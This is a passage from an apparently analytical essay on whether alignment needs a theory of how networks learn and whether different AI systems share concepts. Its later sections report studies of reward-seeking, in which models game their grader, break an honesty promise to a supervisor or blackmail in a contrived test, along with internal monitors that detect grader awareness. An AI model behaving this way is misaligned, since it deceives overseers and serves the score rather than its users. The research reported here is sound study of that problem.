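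Shi and colleagues have a more serious objection to Gröger and colleagues. Correcting the best score over all layers can remove a real trend along with a false one. In one family of language models, the correction changed a trend from +0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction, so they consider it an open question whether networks also converge on overall distances.

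*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes relations between inputs from the distances between them. Its evidence for agreement across a whole dataset comes from the shortest set of links connecting all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links that two networks shared joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this evidence mostly repeats the neighbour test.

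Shared broad categories may not be enough for alignment, because people will need an AI system to distinguish a true report from one that merely convinces them, and both belong to the same category. More encouragingly, Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ordered descriptions within a single category in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But those models all learned from human writing, which may explain the agreement.

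### The same noise, the same picture

Researchers can also compare what networks produce. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven diffusion models trained on the same collection of small photographs. They gave each pair of models the same 10,000 samples of noise and used an automatic measure to count how often both models produced nearly the same picture. Even the least similar pair of models did so 70% of the time.

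The models included both transformers and an older, quite different design called a U-Net. Models with very little training data reproduced their training pictures, but models with plenty of data made new pictures that still matched from model to model, so copying doesn't explain the result.

This probably happens because the task has one right answer. During training, a diffusion model learns to estimate the original picture from a noisy version, and the data determine the best estimate. Suppose each picture is a single pixel, equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has changed it to 0.8. By Bayes's rule, the best estimate of the original is 0.77. Any network that learns the task well has to give about that answer, whatever its design. Older image generators rarely agree like this, and their training generally doesn't determine which noise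 should become which picture.

This is good evidence that very different designs can learn the same function from the same data. It is weaker evidence that they learn the same concepts, because two networks can produce the same picture by different internal steps. When Zhang and colleagues used the models to fill in missing parts of pictures, networks of the same type still produced similar results, but U-Nets and transformers matched each other much less. They suggest this may be because the task gives the networks inputs unlike those in training. If so, agreement between designs is weakest under distribution shift, where people would most like to rely on it.

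### Brains, crows and octopuses

All the systems discussed so far are artificial networks running on similar chips, so brains provide a better test of whether concepts depend on what a system is made of. The early layers of many vision networks learn to detect edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex of mammals do. To compare later stages, researchers show pictures to a person or a monkey and record the brain's activity. They then fit a formula that predicts this activity from a network's response to the same pictures, and test it on new pictures. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks better at recognising objects also gave better predictions of activity in monkeys' visual cortex.

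*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction about brains from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains and networks are both approaching the same model of reality, whatever brings networks closer to that model should also make them more like brains.

Simon and colleagues call the extent of the match controversial and cite *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, a 2023 paper by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. The paper objects that most of these studies measure how well a network predicts brain activity without testing why it does so. Suppose every animal in a set of pictures is furry and every vehicle is smooth. A network that responds only to texture could then predict the activity of a brain that responds only to shape.

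Experimenters have to change one feature at a time to separate the two explanations, and such experiments often find differences between people and networks. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed both a picture of a cat with elephant skin. People usually saw a cat, but networks trained on a standard set of photographs tended to classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues show that a good prediction score is weak evidence that brains and networks share concepts, though they don't show that the two have nothing in common.

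Animals with very different brains sometimes solve similar problems. Chimpanzees strip twigs to fish for termites, and New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to pull grubs out of wood. Their last common ancestor lived roughly 320 million years ago, and crows lack the layered cortex of mammals. In 2015 Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder found neurons in crows that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots, as other researchers had already found in monkeys. This suggests that crows and monkeys share not only an ability but also a similar way of encoding number.

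Octopuses are even more distant relatives. Their last common ancestor with crows and apes lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. Yet octopuses can learn to open jars, and some carry coconut shells to use as shelter later.

These abilities show that intelligence doesn't require a brain built like ours. They are weaker evidence for shared concepts, since an octopus might open a jar without thinking of it as anything like a container. Koepke and colleagues recall the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world. A tick senses warmth and a bat senses echoes, so their worlds may overlap very little. Comparing animals with each other also doesn't test whether concepts depend on the substrate, because crows, apes and octopuses all think with neurons. Testing that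 requires comparing animals with machines, where the dispute over prediction scores is still unsettled.

### Why might systems agree?

How far the agreement extends depends on its cause. If it comes from the world, future AI systems should share it even if they are built by methods we don't yet know. If it comes from how people train networks or from the human writing they train them on, it could disappear when developers change the training method or the data.

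**Structure in the world.** Simon and colleagues note that many kinds of images and sounds have similar statistical patterns, and that word frequencies follow much the same law in many languages. A system that predicts such data well has to capture those patterns. Huh and colleagues add that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few. If there were a million possible representations and each new task ruled out half of those remaining, only about one would be left after 20 tasks. Real tasks overlap, so they would narrow the choice more slowly, and more than one representation might survive.

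**Shared training methods.** Almost all of these networks learned by gradient descent, which tends to find simple solutions. Huh and colleagues think this preference for simplicity is a cause of convergence. Shi and colleagues proved that in one very simple kind of network, the training procedure determines whether separate runs agree on distances. Developers also copy one another's designs and choose those that run well on the available chips.

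Networks may share human concepts because they learned them from humans, who decide what to photograph and how to describe it. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports some evidence for this. Three of the four language models tested reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that didn't look alike. Words on related topics often occur in the same texts, so this similarity between models seems to reflect patterns in human writing more than a shared understanding of meaning.

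The third cause would help developers who want AI to understand what people mean by "honest". But it would not support premise 3, because the concept might fade in a system that learned mostly by trial and error and from little human text. The crows help separate the causes because they don't read and, as far as anyone knows, their brains don't run gradient descent. Their number neurons are therefore evidence that the concept of number comes from structure in the world, but a concept such as honesty could have a different origin.

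Philosophers dispute how much even the first cause would prove. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks trained on different kinds of data arrive at similar structures, but rejects the claim that they are converging on reality itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an old difficulty called the disjunction problem. Suppose something in a network becomes active for every horse and also for cows seen on dark nights. It could represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it could correctly represent "horse or cow in the dark". Measuring correlations cannot settle which, so two networks could match perfectly without our knowing what either one represents.

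### Universal in which worlds?

No concept is useful in every possible world. David Wolpert's 1996 version of the no-free-lunch theorem makes this precise for learning. Suppose a learner has seen three sunny days in a row and must predict whether the fourth will be sunny or rainy. Two four-day sequences begin that way, one ending in sun and the other in rain. If all sequences are equally likely, a learner that expects the weather to stay the same is right half the time, and so is one that expects it to change. The same is true after any other three days, so no rule for learning from the past beats any other.

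Real learners do better because their assumptions suit the world they are in, where weather persists. A concept such as "a spell of fine weather" is useful only where such spells occur. The theorem therefore rules out the strongest reading of premise 3, that all capable systems share features whatever world they face. "Universal" has to mean shared by capable systems in worlds with the same kinds of regularity.

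That is still enough for alignment, since people will build advanced AI in this world. But systems can deal with different parts of it. An AI that trades shares every microsecond deals with different regularities from a robot in a nursing home, and might need few of the same concepts. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that do well at many tasks, and accept that special-purpose ones might not converge.

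### When concepts must translate

The experiments measure how much networks happen to agree. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when agreement is guaranteed. A latent is something a system doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, as people use temperature to explain how a gas behaves. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, and each has a latent that fully explains how the observations are connected. Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be certain that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever latent he uses.

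Her latent has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once the latent is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to determine the latent.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. For example, suppose every pair of gloves in a shop is either red or blue, and each glove has a label with its own random number. The two observations are the left glove and the right glove of a pair. Alice's latent is the colour of the pair. She can learn the colour from either glove, and once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about the right glove from the left one.

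Bob explains the same gloves with a code that combines the pair's colour and the left glove's number, such as "red 417". His code also accounts for everything the two gloves have in common. Anyone who knows the code can read off the colour, so Alice's concept translates into Bob's. Any explanation of why the gloves match must include the colour. Bob's code doesn't translate into Alice's concept, because nobody can work out 417 from "red". His code is not a natural latent, because the right glove doesn't reveal the left glove's number.

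Wentworth and Lorell also proved that Alice can't get this guarantee any other way. Bob could use either glove as his latent, since each trivially explains the connection. Alice's latent must translate into both, so each glove alone has to determine it.

Exact natural latents are rare. If two friends agree about 90% of films, neither one's opinion determines the other's, so no exact natural latent connects them. The theorem therefore allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The batches almost always have the same majority, heads or tails. Seeing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing.

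This is the kind of result premise 3 needs, because it covers any latent Bob might use, whatever he is made of. It would also explain the agreement on broad categories. Either a photograph or its caption is enough to tell that the subject is a car, but often only the photograph shows the pose. This example is an analogy rather than a test of the theorem, since each network in those experiments received only one of the two.

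The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and agree on how to divide the evidence into two parts. It also guarantees only that a translation exists. Interpretability researchers would still have to find the equivalent of "red 417" inside a real network, where it might be spread over thousands of neurons. Wentworth and Lorell give intuitive reasons to expect many kinds of minds to use natural latents, but nobody has proved that honesty or human welfare is one.

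### Sharing a concept of honesty

Even if honesty turns out to be a natural latent and every capable system has the concept, a system can have it without being honest. A con artist needs the concept to judge what an honest person would say and what a victim will believe. An AI system that secretly moves money to balance the books has to know what honest accounts look like. Two systems that represented every statement identically would have a nearest-neighbour overlap of 1, even if one always chose the true statement and the other the most profitable one.

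A shared concept would still be useful to developers who want to tie a system's goals to something it has already learned. But they would have to distinguish it from similar concepts. If people label thousands of statements as honest or dishonest, the labels will fit "statements that people believe are honest" at least as well as "honest statements", and better wherever a lie has fooled the labellers. The developers would also need to know how the system uses the concept, because the same concept can help it tell the truth or work out which lies would succeed.

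## Could a theory of how networks learn be enough?

Someone can accept premise 2 and give up most of premise 3. On this middle view, alignment needs a theory only of the neural networks that developers train, not of crows, aliens and every other possible mind. Such a theory has a definite starting point because researchers already know the rule by which networks learn. But it would be little help with an advanced AI that learned in another way.

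### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of how networks learn is already taking shape. They model it on mechanics because gradients move a network's weights much as forces move objects. They want it to start from the equations of training, make numerical predictions that experiments could refute, and describe the training process, the representations and the final weights together. They also want it to be simple enough to give insight, useful to engineers, and explicit about where it breaks down.

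They offer five kinds of evidence:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Large networks become easier to describe as their size approaches infinity, just as a gas with a vast number of molecules obeys a simple law.
- Simple formulas, such as scaling laws, fit some measurements of real networks.
- Researchers can separate the effects of the settings that developers choose, such as the learning rate, from the rest of training.
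- Networks with different designs and data often end up alike, though closer tests have narrowed the claim that their representations converge.

The simplest solvable networks only multiply and add. Suppose the data contain two separate patterns, with strengths of 4 and 1, and the network learns each with its own pair of equal weights, one after the other. If p is the product of a pair and s is the strength of its pattern, gradient descent with very small steps gives

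rate of change of p = 2p × (s − p)

Each product grows slowly while it is small and stops growing when it reaches s. If both start at 0.01, at time 1.5 the network has learned 99.8% of the strong pattern but only 17% of the weak one. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, so this toy case gives some insight into real training.

### Why sharpness stops rising

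The sharpness of a network's loss is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three types of network to classify small photographs, using several learning rates. The sharpness climbed during training and then hovered at or just above 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It therefore levels off near 200 at a learning rate of 0.01 and near 100 at 0.02.

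To see where this number comes from, suppose the loss in one direction is ½ × c × w², where w is the distance from the bottom of a valley and c is the curvature. The gradient is c × w, so one training step changes w to

(1 − ηc) × w

With η = 0.01 and c = 190, each step multiplies w by −0.9, so the network overshoots the bottom but ends up a little closer to it. With c = 210, each step multiplies w by −1.1, so every overshoot is larger than the last. The boundary is at c = 200. The one-weight network that learned to multiply by three has a curvature of 8, so any learning rate above 0.25 would have moved its weight further from 3 with each step.

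A real network doesn't blow up when it reaches the boundary, because c depends on its other weights. The loss contains ½ × c × w², so gradient descent also pushes those weights to lower c, and the push is proportional to w². The push hardly matters while w is small, but if the swings grow tenfold, it becomes a hundred times stronger and drives the curvature back below 200. The swings then die down, and the curvature can slowly rise again. Researchers have used this account to predict the path the weights take, and the predictions closely match experiments.

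Nobody has a good quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks. The result also describes training that uses all the data at every step, but developers of large models use a small batch at a time and more elaborate learning rules, which the theory covers only partly.

### Tuning a large model on a small one

If the learning rate is too low, training wastes computing power, and if it is too high, training fails. Developers can't afford to try a dozen rates on their largest model. With the usual settings, they also can't copy the best rate from a small model, because the best rate falls as networks get wider (have more neurons in each layer).

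The difficulty arises because a neuron adds up its inputs. Suppose one training step moves each of a neuron's incoming weights by 0.001 in the direction that raises the neuron's total, and each input is about 1. With 100 inputs the total rises by 0.1, but with 10,000 inputs it rises by 10. If developers make the steps for those weights 100 times smaller in the wider network, the total rises by 0.1 there too.

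Greg Yang and colleagues worked out rules of this kind by studying what happens as the width goes to infinity. They found that training can behave in only two ways if it neither stalls nor becomes unstable. Either the network's internal features stay fixed and it learns only how to combine them, or the features themselves adapt to the data. Developers want the second kind, and choosing it determines how each learning rate should depend on width. When they trained transformers of different widths under these rules, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant.

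Rohin Shah doubted that any theory of rationality would be precise enough to build on. A theory of training has better prospects, because developers can already use part of it to choose settings for a model before training it. But the mathematics behind this method describes infinitely wide networks, and doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths.

### What averages leave out

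Most of the laws Simon and colleagues describe concern quantities like loss and sharpness, single numbers that summarise billions of weights. They accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. In their comparison with physics and biology, the study of a model's goals and personality corresponds to psychology, the level farthest from learning mechanics.

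The gas law shows how a theory can leave out a detail that matters. It predicts the air pressure in a room from the temperature and the number of molecules, whatever they are. If one molecule in a thousand is carbon monoxide, the pressure is the same, but the air can kill someone within hours. Simon and colleagues also prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guaranteed limits on the worst case. That is sensible for people who want to train networks efficiently, but premise 1 is about failures that might happen only once.

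*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, across eight models and seven reinforcement learning algorithms, the weight changes that improve a model's reasoning lie almost entirely along one direction and grow steadily. Researchers can therefore extrapolate these changes from early in training, which made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But extrapolated weights are as hard to interpret as trained ones, so a developer could predict them perfectly and still not know whether the model was learning to serve its users or just to get high scores.

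Some people doubt that a theory of deep learning is possible, given that researchers have sought one for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that some of the patterns a theory should explain appeared only in the last few years, and that other sciences also took decades. They agree that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but point out that partial theories already help people choose settings and trace a model's outputs to its training data. Others expect AI to work out the theory first, but Simon and colleagues answer that anyone overseeing AI will still need a theory that humans can follow.

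These are good reasons to think that learning mechanics will achieve its own goals. Others say that researchers need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues largely agree that they need one, but think learning mechanics is necessary too. For alignment, the theory of data may be more urgent.

### Programming by choosing data

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most alignment methods work by shaping the data a model learns from. Developers write example answers, collect human ratings or have a model revise its answers to fit a written list of principles, and then train on the results. They never write the desired values directly into the weights. The data shape the structures that form inside the network, and those structures determine how it behaves in new situations. Developers control the data and care about the behavior, but they do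 not understand what happens in between.

Training data often leave open which of several structures a network will learn. Højmark and colleagues describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, recognising the hospital helps the network score well. Testing it on more X-rays from the same hospitals would not expose the problem.

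Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want researchers to work out which patterns in the data produce which structures in a network, so that they can both interpret those structures and create them. They add that reinforcement learning makes this harder, because the model's own actions affect the data it learns from.

### Two solutions that fit equally well

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues look to singular learning theory to explain which structure a network will learn when two fit the data equally well. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over more than two decades. It mostly concerns an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts by treating every setting of the weights as possible and then assigns more probability to those that fit the data.

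A toy version of the X-ray network has two weights, each between −1 and 1. Recognising the hospital requires one weight to have the right value and the other can be anything, while reading the lungs requires both to be right. A small error in a weight that matters raises the loss by the square of the error, and after n examples the learner can still tolerate an extra loss of about 1/n. Each weight that matters must therefore be within about 1/√n of its right value.

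| Examples | Tolerance | Settings that recognise the hospital | Settings that read the lungs | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.1 | 10% | 1% | 10 to 1 |
| 10,000 | ±0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.001 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1,000 to 1 |

The learner favours the hospital because more settings of the weights produce that solution. The theory measures the complexity of a solution by its local learning coefficient, λ. In this example λ is ½ for each weight that has to be right, so it is ½ for recognising the hospital and 1 for reading the lungs. In general, if two solutions fit equally well, the odds in favour of the simpler one grow roughly as

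n^(λ of the complex solution − λ of the simple solution)

So more data of the same kind makes the learner more confident in the simpler solution, whether or not people wanted that one. This differs from the medical AI example, where extra data failed to show which internal model was right but didn't favour any of them.

Adding X-rays that separate the two solutions helps, but not immediately. Suppose they make the loss of the hospital solution higher by an average of 0.001 per example. Ignoring smaller terms, the learner still prefers that solution as long as

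0.001 × n < ½ × ln n

which is true up to about 4,200 examples. If the difference in λ were 50 instead of ½, the preference would last until about 670,000. Even data that fully specify the right behaviour can therefore leave a learner with a shortcut, if there are too few of them.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues fear that human values, with all their exceptions and fine distinctions, are the complicated solution. But if a model has already learned most of the relevant concepts from human writing, "do what the developers mean" could be fairly simple. Researchers can estimate λ for a solution that a network has already found, but they can't tell from this which other solutions a large network might find.

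The theory also describes Bayesian learning, whereas developers use gradient descent, which may not reach the settings a Bayesian learner would favour. The two seem to behave similarly in some small experiments. In one, transformers first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then later settled on a more complex one that memorised the training problems. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, where it predicts that training should move from simple, poor strategies to complex, good ones. In a small grid-like world, the agent's strategy improved in sudden steps, and its estimated complexity rose at the same times. This is encouraging for the theory, but a grid world is much simpler than a language model.

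### Do developers need to know why it works?

A defender of testing and correction might say that developers can find out how a dataset affects a model by training one on it. There is evidence for and against this.

In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that showed unwanted traits after training on example answers. These included confusion about the date and, in a very contrived test, blackmail. Deleting the example answers that show a trait is often surprisingly ineffective at removing it. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting those prompts altogether did not. Engels and Nanda still don't know which examples, or which features of them, pass on the traits.

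By contrast, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports improving a model's behaviour without a theory of structure. The researchers rewarded the model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. It improved on dozens of measures of aligned behaviour, including some in areas the training did not cover, and the gains persisted when people tried to make it misbehave. But the gains were measured in tests, so they don't show whether the model learned to be good or to recognise what its testers reward.

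Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer defenders of testing with the history of steam engines. Engineers could build the engines by tinkering, but as they raised pressures and temperatures, fatal accidents led the British and French governments to investigate. Safety came to require thermodynamics. They think advanced AI will similarly push the world into unfamiliar conditions. But regular inspection and stronger boilers also prevented explosions, so the example only partly supports their argument.

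They concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, but their hope comes partly from precedents such as astronomy. In 1926 the astronomer Arthur Eddington observed that nothing seems less accessible than the inside of a star, yet physicists could work out what happens there and check their theory against the light it emits.

### Does a model work for its users or its grader?

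In reinforcement learning, a grader (often an automatic program) scores the model's work. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which Højmark and colleagues call "reward-seeking". The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a model for reward-seeking by changing what it believes. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy read the reverse. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies had no such description to imitate. The original model counted as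 reward-seeking to the extent that the copies then wrote code in opposite styles, each following its grader's preference.

The researchers did not put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or take it for a test. They also always included someone else whose preference conflicted with the grader's, because in early trials with only one preference, models assumed that other people shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that an invented European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must support the law.

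To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. The team then applied it to snapshots from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, without the safety training that a released model receives. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later snapshots generally followed the grader more than earlier ones, although the strength of the trend varied. Preferences among users, the leadership and the law changed much less.

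In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so:

| Snapshot | Told the grader rewards finishing the task | Told the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot's honesty depended far more than the early one's on what it believed the grader wanted, although the 9% alone would make it seem the more honest of the two. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests was also much more sensitive to the grader than the original. Changing its beliefs about what the grader wanted moved its behaviour in that direction by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

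This is some of the most direct evidence so far that ordinary training can change what a model is trying to do, but it comes mainly from programming and from one company's models. The method also can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect on snapshots of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and it did not appear. A theory of training should be able to explain why the models differ, which one small replication can't do.

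### How a trait spreads

Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations try to supply part of that theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait can be anything found in some of a model's attempts at a task but not in others, such as reasoning about the grader. They report that experiments with several training pipelines and models support the framework.

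A simple way to think about such pressures is to borrow from population genetics and treat each attempt as an organism and its reward as its fitness. If attempts with a trait get more reward than attempts without it, training makes the trait more common. If the advantage doubles the trait's odds in every round, a trait that starts in one attempt in a thousand reaches 51% of attempts after ten rounds, while one that starts in a tenth of attempts reaches 99%. A trait that never occurs cannot spread this way. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* makes a similar point about a model's starting traits, calling it a case of the rich getting richer. As in genetics, a trait can also spread without increasing reward itself, if it tends to occur in the same attempts as a trait that does.

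The mathematics of fitness is useful here, although Richard Ngo once compared intelligence to fitness to cast doubt on a simple theory of intelligence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests an equation of this kind on a language model. The model's developers fitted one constant to a single training run, then used measurements from before training to predict how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.79. With the same constant, the developers also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward schemes. But as with the sickle-cell gene, somebody has to measure the inputs, which here are how common a trait is and how much reward comes with it.

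Van der Weij and colleagues also predict that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. In 1,000 rounds of training on a single environment, a trick that works only there can earn reward every time. If those rounds are spread evenly across 100 environments, the trick is useful in about 10 of the rounds, while working out what the grader rewards may help in all of them. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however unlikely it was at the start.

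If this is right, training a model on more varied environments could backfire. Developers often add variety so that the model can't rely on a narrow trick, but they might replace many narrow tricks with one general one. However, the same reasoning favours any strategy that works in every environment, including an honest effort to do what the developers intend. Which strategy the model learns would depend on how common each is at the start and how often the grader rewards something the developers didn't want. The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because they come from one run and can't separate the effect of variety from that of more training. A proper test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, using the same amount of computation for each.

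### Interpretability in 2026

Traits are easiest to count when they show in a model's behaviour or written reasoning, but reward-seeking may show in neither. OpenAI reports that by the end of capability-focused training, some models reasoned so elaborately about how people might be assessing them that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. Looking inside the network might help researchers detect such traits.

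Simon and colleagues describe interpretability as still largely qualitative. Researchers have found many features that people can understand, and circuits that combine them, but have not agreed on a mathematical definition of a feature. Much of the work assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Learning mechanics might show when those assumptions hold.

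Some researchers want a full scientific explanation of how networks work, while others mostly want tools for particular problems. Full explanation has seemed hopeless to many people because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, disputes this, according to a summary by Africa (2026) in *David Africa's Shortform*. In an audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata judged that about 90% of neurons had one main job and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If that is true of other models, researchers could explain a network neuron by neuron far more easily than they expected. Africa calls it a working hypothesis. Even a complete list of what neurons do wouldn't explain how they combine to produce a goal.

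The practical camp has results that bear more directly on reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues describe two that Anthropic published. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found a difference between how the network represented environments where cheating was easy and those where it was hard, and the difference grew during training. When they suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Unlike the monitor's finding, which is only a correlation, this intervention shows that the model was using the representation.

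The equations for spreading traits take figures like that 5% as inputs. If researchers could measure a hidden trait early in training, and how much reward it brings, they might forecast whether it will take over before they pay for the rest of the run. They could make such forecasts only for traits they had thought to look for, and a monitor that works on one model may miss the same trait in the next.

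## What can be done if advanced AI may arrive before the theory?

Developers can already use a theory of how networks learn to choose a model's settings, but they can't yet use it to work out the model's goals, and models keep improving. Anyone who thinks that people need a theory to align advanced AI but not to build it has to plan for the AI coming first. One option is to carry on with testing and correction, which gambles that premise 2 is false. Another is to leave the theory to AI, which means relying on systems that nobody yet knows how to align. Other options include working on the most general parts of the theory now, developing AI more slowly or differently, and uploading human minds.

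### Start on the theory now

If premise 3 is right, what researchers learn now about all capable agents would still apply even if developers abandoned neural networks. In a comment on riceissa's essay, Vanessa Kosoy describes three plans for using such work, ordered from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Plan | What researchers would have | Kosoy's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A | A mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof or very solid evidence that the algorithm meets the definition | Cryptography |
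| B | The definition, a practical algorithm, an impractical one that provably meets the definition, and informal reasons to think the practical one is as well aligned | Q-learning and deep Q-learning |
| C | Rigorous models of every way alignment could fail, and informal reasons to think a certain algorithm avoids them all | The theory of overfitting |

Plan A, like cryptography, allows for something short of a complete proof. To break an encryption method that Michael Rabin published in 1979, an eavesdropper has to find square roots modulo N, where N is the product of two secret primes. If N = 77, for example, both 2² and 9² leave a remainder of 4 when divided by N, and the difference between the roots, 9 − 2 = 7, is one of the primes. The same trick works for large numbers, so anyone who can reliably find these roots can also factor N. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so trust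 in the method also depends on decades of failed attempts to factor large numbers quickly. A similar result for alignment would show that a system can go wrong only if some specific, well-tested assumption is false.

Plan B relies on a resemblance between two algorithms. Q-learning keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate part of the way towards

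reward + γ × (best estimate in the next situation)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The estimates provably converge to the right values if the program tries everything often enough and its steps shrink at a suitable rate. But a video game has far too many possible screens for a table. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to estimate the values instead, and DeepMind used it to train programs that play dozens of Atari games. The proof doesn't cover the network.

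John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy gave a simple example of what can go wrong. There are two situations with one action each. The first leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, and there is never any reward, so both values should be 0. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and estimates w for the first situation and 2w for the second. If γ is 0.9 and w is 1, the target in both cases is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The first estimate is 0.8 too low and the second is 0.2 too high. The second error counts double, because a change in w moves that estimate twice as far, so the overall push on w is

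0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4

The larger the weight, the more each update increases it, so the estimates grow without limit. A table would have brought both estimates down to 0. Deep Q-learning has features that make such growth less likely, but the example shows the risk in plan B, which is that the practical algorithm can have a fault that the provably sound one lacks.

Plan C is less demanding. A learner overfits when it memorises accidents in its training examples and does badly on new ones. The concept of VC dimension helps people reason about overfitting. It is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "approve a loan if income is above t" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can approve or reject any one applicant but can't approve the poorer of two applicants and reject the richer. If a family of rules can fit any labels,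 fitting the training labels is no evidence that it will get new cases right.

Kosoy says such concepts make people's reasoning more precise even when nobody can calculate the numbers. But they can also mislead. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can memorise random labels, yet the same networks do well on new pictures when trained on real labels. The VC dimension gave no reason to expect that. A theory could describe a failure exactly without letting people predict whether a particular network will have it.

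Kosoy thinks a "sane civilization" would not build human-level AI until it could carry out plan A. In practice, she would use the best plan that is ready when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. Rohin Shah found her plans more promising than MIRI's work because all three directly concern the AI that people will eventually build. Kosoy answered that some of MIRI's topics matter for her plans too. For example, an AI has to translate its user's knowledge from the user's point of view to its own, which requires a theory of what would have happened if things had been different.

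Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of agent foundations, came to think that advanced AI would arrive too soon for this research to have much effect. David Manheim considers that conclusion premature. If governments manage to slow AI down, theorists will have longer than the technical trend suggests. He also argues that oversight and present alignment methods might control human-level AI for a decade or two, which would give researchers time to develop the theory that superintelligence will require. The research is also cheap, and the mathematicians who do it would not necessarily be good at experiments on neural networks.

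This argument supports funding some theory but gives little reason to rely on it. The hoped-for decade or two depends on the success of methods that premise 2 gives people reason to distrust, and AI has advanced a long way since Manheim wrote. Even Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations full time, wrote in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that one more person would generally do more good by helping to slow AI down. He continued with theory because he is better at it. Altair uses proofs to understand how systems behave and doesn't expect to prove any AI safe. He hopes the proofs will eventually help people tell whether a trained network contains an agent, or design a powerful system whose effects stay within a limited area.

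### Build AI that people understand

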